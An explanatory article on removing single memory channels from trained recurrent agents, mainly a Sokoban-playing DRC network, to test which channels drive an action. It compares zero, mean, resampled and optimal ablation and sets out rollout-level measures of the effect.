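# Removing single recurrent channels to explain a trained agent's actions

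## Recurrent agents, channels and what it means to filter one out

A recurrent agent is a trained program that picks each action using its current observation and a memory carried over from earlier steps. The memory is an array of numbers, divided into units or, in networks that work on images and grids, into channels. Researchers remove a channel (also called ablating it or filtering it out) by overwriting its numbers while the agent is acting with a value that carries no information about the current situation, most simply zero. If the agent then acts differently, the channel had a part in the original action. If the action stays the same, either the channel had no part in it or other channels carried the same information.

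Suppose an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a small grid, moves left when it could also have moved up, down or right. Which of the 96 channels in its memory made it go left?

This agent has a channel whose values are high just before left moves, but that match is only weak evidence that the channel causes them, because the network might compute the value and never use it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* about probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact, but they argue, following Kenneth Li and colleagues, that researchers must also change the activations and see the behaviour change accordingly to show that the network uses it.

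### Policies, rollouts and the LSTM

An agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) defines the policy on the whole history of observations. We can write this as $\pi_\theta(a \mid x_0,\dots,x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $\theta$ denotes the trained weights. A recurrent agent summarises the earlier observations in a state $s_{t-1}$, then computes the new state and the action from $s_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so it doesn't go back over the history at every step.

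A rollout is a run of the agent in its environment, in which each action changes what the agent observes next. This complicates removal experiments, because one changed move puts the agent on a different square, and from then on the board differs from the one in the original run.

A common form of memory is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network layer that stores two vectors. The cell state $c$ is an internal store; the hidden state $h$ is the version of it that other parts of the network receive. With $x_t$ now standing for the layer's input, one update is

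$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \tanh(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
j_t &= \sigma(W_{jx}x_t + W_{jh}h_{t-1} + b_j)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + j_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and biases. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

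The candidate $i$ is the new content that could be added to the cell state $c$, and the input gate $j$ sets how much of it is added. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state $h$. A unit with $f$ near 1 and both $j$ and $o$ near 0 can hold a value in $c$ for many steps while passing almost none of it to $h$. So "removing a unit" is ambiguous unless we specify whether the removal changes $h$, $c$ or both.

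(The letters here are those of the later work on the Sokoban agent. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, use $i$ for the input gate, and their gates also depend directly on the cell state, through an extra term that the Sokoban agent lacks.)

### From single numbers to maps

In an ordinary LSTM, a channel is one unit, meaning one position in the vectors $h$ and $c$. Removing a channel from the hidden state overwrites a single number.

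Shi and colleagues wanted to forecast rainfall over the next few hours from radar maps, and an ordinary LSTM suited the job badly. It treats the map as a long list and connects every entry to every other, with nothing in its structure to mark which places are neighbours. Their alternative, the ConvLSTM, keeps the grid. The inputs, the gates, $h$ and $c$ all become stacks of two-dimensional maps, and a convolution, written $*$, replaces each matrix product. The input gate, for example, becomes

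$$j_t = \sigma(W_{jx} * x_t + W_{jh} * h_{t-1} + b_j).$$

A convolution computes each square's new value as a weighted sum of the values at that square and its near neighbours in all the input maps, using the same weights at every square. An ordinary LSTM is a convolutional LSTM whose grid has one square.

Each map in the stack is a channel. The weights are the same everywhere on the grid, so a channel applies the same computation to every square and its surroundings, which makes the whole map the natural thing to remove. There is also some direct evidence that the maps line up with the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a Sokoban agent with the same kind of memory on 8×8 boards. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in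 which a box would next leave it. Probes given only the memory values at the square itself did almost as well as probes given the surrounding 3×3 patch.

On a 10×10 board, filtering out one hidden-state channel wipes a hundred numbers at once. Suppose the channel marks the squares from which a box will later move left. Zeroing it deletes the left push the agent is about to make, along with any left pushes due twenty steps later at the other end of the board. The same removal can therefore change the current move through one square and cause the agent to fail the level later through another. An experimenter who cares only about the current move can edit a single square instead, but that tests the effect of that square rather than of the whole channel.

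### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban the agent walks around a grid of floor squares and walls and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels come from the Boxoban collection. Each is 10×10 with four boxes and four targets, and since the outer ring is always wall, the playable area is 8×8. The collection has an easy ("unfiltered") set, a medium set and a hard set, which Guez and colleagues built by keeping levels that earlier agents had failed to solve.

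The main agent studied in this area uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture, which Guez and colleagues introduced. DRC($D$, $N$) stacks $D$ ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack $N$ times before each move. Each run of the stack is called a tick, and each move in the game is called a step. The version of most interest is DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues trained a copy in 2024 and released it, and later analyses of single channels use that copy.

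Within a step, the computation of layer $d$ at tick $n$ is

$$c_d^n,\; h_d^n = \mathrm{ConvLSTM}_d\left(e_t,\; h_{d-1}^n,\; c_d^{n-1},\; h_d^{n-1}\right).$$

Here $e_t$ is the encoded image of the board, which two convolutions produce from an image with one pixel per square. Every layer receives it at every tick. The second input is the hidden state of the layer below or, for the lowest layer, the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. The last two inputs are the layer's own memory from the previous tick, which at the first tick of a step is the memory from the end of the previous step. With three layers and three ticks, the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move.

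Two further inputs help information spread across the board. A 3×3 convolution moves information only one square at a time, so the network also takes the mean and maximum of each hidden map over the whole board, combines them linearly and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. The second input is a map that marks the border.

Each layer has 32 channels, for a total of 96. Every channel has one map in the hidden state and one in the cell state, and the full memory holds 19,200 numbers. At the next tick, each hidden map feeds the sums behind $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ for all 32 channels of its own layer. It also feeds the same sums in the next layer in the loop. Removing one hidden map therefore disturbs many sums at once, and the disturbance can spread for as long as the removal lasts.

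The open copy has 1,285,125 parameters. Guez and colleagues printed 2,042,376 for their DRC(3,3), but Taufeeque and colleagues report from private communication with them that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors. The open copy trained for about two billion steps on 900,000 easy levels using IMPALA, a standard actor-critic reinforcement learning method in which the network learns both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The agent received +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step. (The 2019 paper gives the step penalty as −0.01.) The trained agent solves 99.3% of the easy test levels, 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard ones.

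The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need a memory to retain hidden facts. But it can use one to carry unfinished computation from step to step, and this seems to matter on harder levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move, its success rate on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. Memory is less necessary on easy levels. To help sort levels by difficulty, Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-tick version that reset its memory to the starting value at every step, and it still solved around 95% of the easy set. An agent trained with a memory may depend on it even where it could have learned to do without. Still, a removal experiment on easy levels could well show little effect from a channel that matters on hard ones.

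The output gate affects how to interpret the removal of a channel. In a standard LSTM, this gate is a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1 and the hidden value always has the same sign as the cell value. The open copy uses $\tanh$ instead, so the gate can be negative and flip the sign. A strongly negative value in a channel therefore does not mean that the feature it represents is absent, and some channels mark planned moves with negative values.

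The other detail is that the action head receives only the top layer's hidden state. At the end of the last tick, the network flattens that layer's 32 hidden maps into 3,200 numbers and passes them to the head, a small network with 256 hidden units that scores the four moves. (Its first layer holds most of the parameters, some 0.8 million.) In the 2019 design, the encoded board also fed directly into the output, though Guez and colleagues found that removing this connection made little difference. In the open copy, the 64 channels of the two lower layers, every cell-state map and the picture of the board can affect a move only by changing the top layer's hidden state. If a channel in the lowest layer was responsible for the left move, removing it must therefore change at least one of those 32 maps.

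### How the channels get their names

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) names each channel by its layer, type of activation and channel number, counting layers from 0. L2H29 is channel 29 of the hidden state in layer 2, the top layer. L2C29 would be the cell-state map of the same channel, and L2O29 its output gate.

The 2024 paper counts layers from 1 and uses C for "channel", not for the cell state, so its L3C29 is the same map as L2H29. Both papers also use the same network. The release page, *Trained learned planners*, lists the best DRC(3,3) under the run name bkynosqi, and the 2025 paper gives that run name for the network whose channels its authors labelled by hand.

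The channel names don't include the tick, which can matter. L2H27 signals at the last tick that the next move is left, but at the first tick of a step it responds to the agent's own position. Zeroing it at all three ticks removes both signals, so an experimenter would need a second run, zeroing it only at the last tick, to tell which signal the left move depended on.

A map can also be slightly offset from the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels show their pattern a square or so away from where it belongs, and they estimated a correction for each one. The offset matters when editing a single square, but not when removing a whole map.

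### Ablation, intervention, attribution

An intervention is any deliberate change to an activation. An ablation is an intervention that removes information by replacing the activation with an uninformative value, called the replacement value. Setting a channel high at a chosen square to see whether this makes the agent go left is an intervention but not an ablation, because it adds information.

In machine learning, "ablation" can also mean training a new network without some part. *LSTM* (2015) compared variants of the layer this way, and networks without a forget gate did significantly worse on all three of its data sets. Guez and colleagues did the same with parts of the DRC. Without the board-wide means and maxima, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. A network trained without a part can learn another way to do the task, but an agent that loses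 a channel in the middle of a level can't, so one kind of result can't be used in place of the other.

The practice of removing parts of a trained network comes from lesion studies of the brain. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all speech, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and concluded that the region was used for speech. Physiologists had already been removing brain tissue from animals to see which abilities the animals lost. Researchers can remove an exact part of a network, undo the removal, and repeat it on the same situation, which no neurologist could do with a brain. Both methods share a weakness, though, because the researcher observes a damaged system, which may not behave like the healthy system minus one function.

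Removal and setting answer different questions. A channel is necessary for an action if removing it changes the action, and sufficient if setting it produces the action. Write $a(k \leftarrow v)$ for the action that the agent takes when channel $k$ has the value $v$ and everything upstream of it is as it was. If the agent's ordinary action is left and $r$ is the replacement value, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
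\text{necessary:}\quad & a(k \leftarrow r) \neq \text{left}\\
\text{sufficient:}\quad & a(k \leftarrow v) = \text{left for some chosen } v,\\
& \text{on a step where the agent would otherwise do something else.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Both depend on the situation. The first also depends on the choice of $r$, and the second on what the rest of the memory contains at the time.

A channel can be sufficient for an action without being necessary. For example, a head might score "left" by adding two channels, each with the value 1, while "up" has a fixed score of 0.8. Left wins by 2 to 0.8. If either channel is removed, left still wins by 1 to 0.8, so neither is necessary. If both are removed, the agent goes up. Starting with both channels at 0, setting either one to 1 makes the agent go left, so each is sufficient. A channel can also be necessary without being sufficient. One that encodes where the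 walls are might be necessary for nearly every sensible move, yet no value of it would reliably make the agent go left.

Attribution goes further than either test by assigning each channel a share of the responsibility for the chosen action. The obvious score is how far the probability of "left" falls when the channel is removed, but these scores need not add up to the channels' combined effect. In the two-channel example, if the score only records whether the agent still goes left, each channel scores zero, although together they account for the whole choice. The Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a component over all possible orders of adding the components, would give each channel half.

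## Ways of removing a channel

The experimenter has to choose the replacement value $r$, and the same channel in the same situation can be necessary for a left move with one value and unnecessary with another. The experimenter also has to choose whether to make the change in the hidden map, the cell map, a gate or the outgoing weights. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the measure of the effect and the set of comparison inputs implicit, although the outcome depends on all three.

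### What to put in the channel's place

Write $h_k(x)$ for the ordinary value of channel $k$ in situation $x$. For a recurrent agent, a situation includes the current memory as well as the board. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the collection of situations that the experimenter draws on, such as every step of a thousand rollouts on medium levels. The usual replacement values are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & r = 0\\
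\text{mean:}\quad & r = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\,[h_k(x')]\\
\text{resampled:}\quad & r = h_k(x'), \text{ with } x' \text{ drawn at random from } \mathcal D\\
\text{optimal:}\quad & r = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(\pi(x;\,k\leftarrow v),\ \pi(x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line, $\pi(x)$ is the intact agent's action probabilities, and $\pi(x; k\leftarrow v)$ is its action probabilities with channel $k$ set to $v$. The function $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between the two, and is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when they are equal.

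*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls all four methods total ablations because $r$ does not depend on the current situation. Adding random noise to the channel is only a partial ablation, since the noisy value still contains some of the original information. Counterfactual ablation is also partial. It takes the value from a situation that differs from the current one only in the fact of interest. For Sokoban, that might be the same board with one target moved.

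Zero ablation removes everything the channel contributes, including any constant amount it usually adds, and shows what the agent would do without it. A participant in the forum exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation* argues that this is the right choice for someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. But zero may not be neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that in language models there is no reason to expect a component's resting value to be zero. In the Sokoban agent, some channels go negative at obstacles, so zeroing them there raises their values and removes a warning about the obstacle.

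Mean ablation keeps the channel's typical level and removes only its variation. But the mean can be a value the channel never takes. For example, a channel that is 1 on half of all steps and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5. If the channel is a map, averaging each square separately gives a faint picture of where left pushes tend to happen on Boxoban levels, while averaging over squares as well gives every square the same value. Either way, the rest of the network may receive a weak signal of a left push at squares where it normally receives a clear signal that there is or isn't one.

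Resampling avoids this by replacing the channel's map with one the network produced in another situation. It tests whether the action depends on the channel's value in the current situation. Lawrence Chan and colleagues prefer it in *Causal scrubbing*, arguing that zero and mean ablation take a model "off distribution in an unprincipled manner", meaning into internal states unlike those it normally has. Still, a realistic map can conflict with the current situation. For example, a map from another level might mark a left push through a wall. The new map can also steer the agent towards a particular wrong move, as the forum exchange notes, so a single draw is weak evidence and it makes sense to average the effect over many.

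### Two channels that change places

Suppose the agent chooses between left and right, and two channels set the log-odds of left:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = 2h_1 + h_2 - 1.5.$$

At the current step $h_1 = 0.9$ and $h_2 = 0.6$. Over many rollouts, $h_1$ averages 0.8 and $h_2$ averages 0.1.

| Change | Log-odds of left | P(left) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| $h_1$ set to zero | −0.9 | 0.29 |
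| $h_2$ set to zero | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| $h_1$ set to its mean | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| $h_2$ set to its mean | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Zeroing ranks $h_1$ far above $h_2$, but mean ablation ranks $h_2$ higher. If $w$ is a channel's weight and $\bar h$ its mean, zeroing lowers the log-odds of left by $wh$ and mean ablation lowers them by $w(h-\bar h)$. These amounts are 1.8 and 0.2 for $h_1$, and 0.6 and 0.5 for $h_2$. The first channel is nearly always high, so it adds about 1.6 to the log-odds at almost every step, and mean ablation leaves that part in place. The second is usually low but is high now, so mean ablation removes most of its contribution.

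$h_2$ better explains why the agent went left at this step when it often doesn't, while $h_1$ better explains what the move depends on in total. The choice of $r$ also affects whether $h_1$ counts as necessary. An agent that always takes the likelier move would switch to right in only one row of the table, so $h_1$ is necessary with $r=0$ but not with $r=0.8$. If $h_1$ never falls below, say, 0.7 in practice, the 0.29 describes an agent in a state it never enters by itself.

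*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head in a language model the same way, into a reference mean plus a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study used zero ablation, so it treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

The two methods also disagree in practice. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed language-model units that respond to grammar using both methods and compared the resulting losses in accuracy. The losses had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the seven models, all with mean activations very close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero. An experimenter can therefore compute the channel means first, since the choice of method matters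 little if they are near zero.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson observe that a replacement can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the situation as a different one or send it into a state that makes no sense. Someone measuring a component's importance wants only the effect of deletion but gets a mixture of the two.

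In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart, and it gives the correct label probability 1. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label probability 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label probability 1 and the loss is infinite, nearly all of it because the inserted value misleads the classifier (spoofing).

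Optimal ablation picks the constant that does the least damage on average. No other total ablation can do less. Any such method draws its replacement $R$ independently of the situation, so its expected loss is an average over constants:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[g(R)\big] \ \ge\ \min_v g(v), \qquad g(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(\pi(x;k\leftarrow v),\pi(x)\big).$$

There is generally no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In the two-channel example, the log-odds are linear in each channel, so the mean is already optimal if damage is measured by the squared change in log-odds. The mean can be a poor choice when the later computation is strongly nonlinear, as in an LSTM with its gates.

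Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences in which it has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. They argue that the extra damage from the other methods is all spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacements do. If so, most of the effect in a typical zero-ablation experiment on this task comes from the value put in. The ratios could be quite different for an agent playing Sokoban.

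The loss compares the damaged agent with the intact agent and does not measure how well either plays. A removal that led to a better move would still count as damage, which is appropriate when the aim is to explain the action the intact agent took.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation has limits. If a channel always conveys something definite, there may be no neutral constant. The fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use for the task. They consider this unlikely in complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. That argument is less convincing for the Sokoban agent, which has five channels just for boxes moving left. With agents, a constant fitted on steps from intact rollouts may also stop being optimal once the damaged agent reaches situations that the intact agent would have avoided.

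### Where to make the change

The LSTM update ends with $c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + j_t\odot i_t$ and $h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$. When the replacement value is zero, replacing a channel's forget gate $f$ has the same effect as replacing its incoming cell state. Zeroing the candidate $i$ is likewise the same as zeroing the input gate $j$, and zeroing the output gate $o$ is the same as zeroing $h$. That leaves three different experiments: discarding the old content, blocking the new content, and hiding the content from the rest of the network. These equivalences no longer hold when the replacement values are means.

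Removal from the hidden state and removal from the cell state differ in what survives. Take one square of one channel, with $c=1$, $f=0.9$ and $o=0.8$, and suppose that $j\odot i$ adds 0.1 at each tick. The hidden value is $0.8\tanh(1)=0.61$. If the experimenter zeroes $h$ for one tick, everything that reads the channel receives 0, but the store is intact. At the next tick $c$ is still 1 and $h$ is back at 0.61. (In the real network the gates would shift a little too, since they depend on $h$.)

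Suppose the experimenter zeroes $c$ just after the network has computed $h$. The readers still receive the usual 0.61, so nothing changes at first. At the next tick $c$ is only 0.1 and $h$ is 0.08, and the channel takes many ticks to recover. Zeroing $c$ at the last tick of a step can't affect the current move, because the action head receives only $h$. If $f$ had been near 0, zeroing $c$ would have made almost no difference even at later ticks, since the network was about to discard the content.

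Taufeeque and colleagues ran a related experiment on the open DRC(3,3). At the first tick of every step, they replaced one type of activation with its mean, in all 32 channels of all three layers at once, and measured how much the share of levels solved fell.

| Activation set to its mean | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| Forget gate $f$ | 2.66% |
| Cell state $c$ | 21.28% |
| Hidden state $h$ | 100% |
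| $i$, $j$ or $o$, each on its own | 100% |

The falls are relative to the intact agent, and 100% means that the agent solved no levels.

With $f$ and $c$ at their means, the cell update is approximately $c \approx \mu + j\odot i$, where $\mu$ is a constant. Information from earlier steps still gets in through the previous hidden maps, which help to set $i$, $j$ and $o$. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that most of the information from the previous hidden state takes this route. The first two rows therefore don't show that the agent hardly uses its memory, and removing a single channel from the cell state might have no effect even if the agent uses that channel.

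These figures are for whole groups, so the effect of removing a single channel cannot be calculated from them. Taufeeque and colleagues did find that the forget gate is important in the channels that accumulate the agent's next move, which are among those that someone explaining a single action would most want to test. The 100% results are also hard to interpret. With only $j$ at its mean, $i$ and $o$ still varied with the board, so the network had not lost all its information, yet it solved nothing. The odd states that the replacement created may have caused some of that collapse.

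The experimenter can also cut the weights that leave a channel. In the DRC, each hidden map has 256 outgoing kernels (4 sums × 32 channels × 2 layers), plus connections from its board-wide mean and maximum. Maps in the top layer also connect to the action head. Cutting all of these connections is the same as zeroing the hidden map, but the experimenter can cut only some of them to find out which parts of the network that receive the map mattered.

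Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the kernels connecting the channels for two directions, on a level where a box had two equally good routes to its target, one starting down and the other starting right. Normally these channels suppress each other until only one route stays active. With the kernels zeroed, both routes stayed active. Removing either channel could not have shown this, because it would have erased one of the routes.

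*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that cutting weights can also give a different result from inserting a value from another situation. This is because the effect of a removal depends only on the value already there, while the effect of an insertion depends on the incoming value. In one example, the decision flips if a score moves by 1. Removing any single component moves the score by one half, so none is necessary, yet inserting a new value into any one of them flips the decision.

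The network may undo a very small removal. Suppose the experimenter zeroes the mark for a left push at one square during one tick. The DRC has kernels that extend a route from each square to its neighbours, so the neighbouring marks may restore the missing one a tick later. An unchanged action would then be weak evidence that the mark was irrelevant. Zeroing the whole map at all three ticks prevents this, but it also deletes the channel's plans for the rest of the board.

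### Resampling in a maze-solving agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of resampling in a trained agent. The agent walks through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It computes each move from the current image alone, so a change to a channel affects that move but does not carry over within the network to the next.

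In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes ignores the cheese and heads for that corner. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 map. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 whose high values track the cheese's position. They ran the network on one maze, stored these 11 maps, and substituted them for the corresponding maps while the network computed a move for another maze. Then they checked the most likely move at that maze's decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split.

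Over 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place and the rest of the maze differed. Ordinary resampling would have shown only that the 11 channels affect the move. Keeping the cheese in the same place shows that they do so largely by carrying the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

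A control gave less clear results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the 11 cheese channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Swapping 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Cheese location therefore affected the result for the cheese channels but apparently not for the others, though even the same-location swap had a larger effect than the control. The researchers call this somewhat weaker than their hypothesis would predict. They suggest that they may have picked unusually influential channels, and that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

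The team's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives figures for resampling single channels. Resampling channel 55, one of the 11, changed the action probabilities by 0.31% when the values came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and by 0.18% when they came from mazes with it in the same place. For channel 52, which the team picked at random, both figures were 0.06%. The team had also zeroed channel 55 in dozens of mazes, which reliably but only slightly weakened the agent's pull towards the cheese.

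The same test requires more decisions in a recurrent agent, because the experimenter must choose which step and tick of another rollout to take the replacement map from. That map contains traces of what happened earlier in its rollout. To match the two situations on one fact, as Mini and colleagues matched the location of the cheese, the experimenter would also have to match the relevant history.

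### Unfamiliar internal states

All of these methods can put a network into an internal state that it never reached in training. If the agent then changes its move, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the channel. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) shows that common interventions do produce such states. Some of the changes are harmless because they lie in directions that later layers ignore. Others activate hidden pathways, so the network produces its output by a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

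Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the two apart. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this is hard partly because nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a penalty for them when fitting an intervention, but they tested this only in simple settings.

Li and Janson reply that the objection, taken literally, would rule out almost every experiment of this kind. One can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone gives a combination that would practically never occur. This applies to resampling too, even though the inserted value is realistic by itself. In their view, an unfamiliar state does no harm if the later computation treats the new value as it would have treated the old one. Keeping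 the state familiar doesn't guarantee a sound result, because the network may respond as if it were in a different situation. This seems right, but one still has to find out how the later computation treats the new value.

One could instead train the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so that it learns to work with missing values. Zeroing a channel would then measure the effect of deleting it fairly well, but the experimenter would be studying a different network. Li and Janson also expect such a network to spread each computation over more components, which would make single removals less informative.

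For an already trained agent, the more practical checks are to repeat the removal with different replacement values and to remove other channels for comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reran its main comparison with zero, mean and counterfactual replacement. With mean replacement, removing the neurons most associated with one kind of task cut accuracy on that kind by 6.2 percentage points and on other kinds by 0.6, which would be surprising if the replacement were merely causing general confusion. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so the first figure alone would look like much stronger evidence than it is.

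Recurrence adds to the problem, because the network feeds an unfamiliar state back into itself at the next tick. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues limited this by replacing channels with the values that the network computes from the previous board when it starts with an empty memory. Such values occur at the second step of every level, though not alongside other channels that have been running for longer.

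## Measuring the effect on actions during a rollout

After replacing the channel's value, the experimenter can easily measure the effect on the agent's actions at a single step, because the intact and altered networks can start from the same memory and board. Measuring the effect over a whole rollout is harder, because the boards differ once the altered agent makes a different move.

### The procedure

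Replaying a recorded rollout avoids most of this difficulty, so it makes sense to do that before letting the altered agent act on its own.

1. Run the intact agent on a level. At every step $t$, store the observation $x_t$, the memory $s_{t-1}$ from the end of the previous step, the action probabilities $\pi_t$ and the chosen action $a_t$.
2. Return to the first step. Load the stored memory, show the network the stored observation, and overwrite channel $k$ with the replacement value. The network now produces altered probabilities, $\pi_t^{-k}$.
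3. Compare $\pi_t^{-k}$ with $\pi_t$.
4. Go to the next stored observation and do the same. Either reload the stored memory, so that each step tests a fresh removal, or carry the altered memory forward.
5. Repeat for every channel and for many levels.
6. Run the altered agent live from the start of each level. Record its moves, its total reward and whether it solves the level.

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) used a version of the replay on VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from the screen image. VPT's memory is a transformer that looks back over the last 128 frames rather than an LSTM, but the procedure still applies. They recorded 300 frames of play, about 15 seconds. At every frame they zeroed each of 8,192 attention outputs, restoring it before zeroing the next.

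That takes about 2.5 million single-frame tests, which is feasible. A full live rollout of VPT takes roughly 15 minutes of CPU time, so running 100 for each output would take about 23 years of CPU time.

### Four measures of the effect

For a rollout of $T$ steps, the usual measures are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{drop in log-probability:}\quad & \Delta_t = \log \pi_t(a_t) - \log \pi_t^{-k}(a_t)\\
\text{share of changed top actions:}\quad & F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_a \pi_t(a) \neq \arg\max_a \pi_t^{-k}(a)\Big]\\
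\text{KL divergence:}\quad & D_t = \sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t^{-k}(a)}\\
\text{change in return:}\quad & \Delta G = \bar G - \bar G^{-k}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\bar G$ is the average total reward per level. For the change in solve rate, $G$ is 1 if the agent solves the level and 0 if it doesn't. Return and solve rate require live runs, while the other three measures can be computed on a replay.

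The measures can rank channels differently. Suppose the agent went left, and removing each of three channels has these effects:

| Channel removed | Left | Up | Down | Right | $\Delta_t$ | Top action changes? | $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 | No | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | No | 0.45 |
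| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | Yes | 0.08 |

Removing channel B produces by far the largest KL divergence, but it doesn't change the probability of going left. It only changes what the agent would probably have done instead. The log-probability drop therefore doesn't detect B's effect, which is fine for explaining why the agent went left but not for explaining why it preferred left to up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of methods that score only the chosen action.

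They also describe SARFA, a score by Puri and colleagues that combines the two kinds of information. Let $\Delta p$ be the fall in the chosen action's probability, and let $D'$ be the KL divergence over the other actions, rescaled to sum to 1. The score is

$$\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D'}.$$

The score is high only if removing the channel makes the chosen action less likely and leaves the relative probabilities of the other actions roughly unchanged. It therefore favours channels that are specific to the chosen action. A channel that matters a great deal for moving left and for every other action, such as one that encodes the walls, would score lower.

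The share of changed top actions is the easiest measure to interpret, but it leaves out channel A and gives a switch between two nearly tied actions the same weight as a complete reversal. Averaging over steps can also hide important changes. If a removal changes the top action at 2 steps out of 60, $F$ is only 3%, but one of those steps may be the push that traps a box in a corner, so the step-by-step values are worth keeping.

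Solve rate is a coarse measure of how removing a channel affects actions. A fall doesn't show which action changed, and the rate can stay the same even when actions change, because the agent may have taken another route. Return is slightly finer for the Sokoban agent, since each extra step lowers it by 0.1. Jucys and colleagues found, in work on VPT, that reward often shows little more than whether the agent still functions. They cite an earlier experiment in which removing one attention head clearly changed VPT's preference for attacking but not its success at the task.

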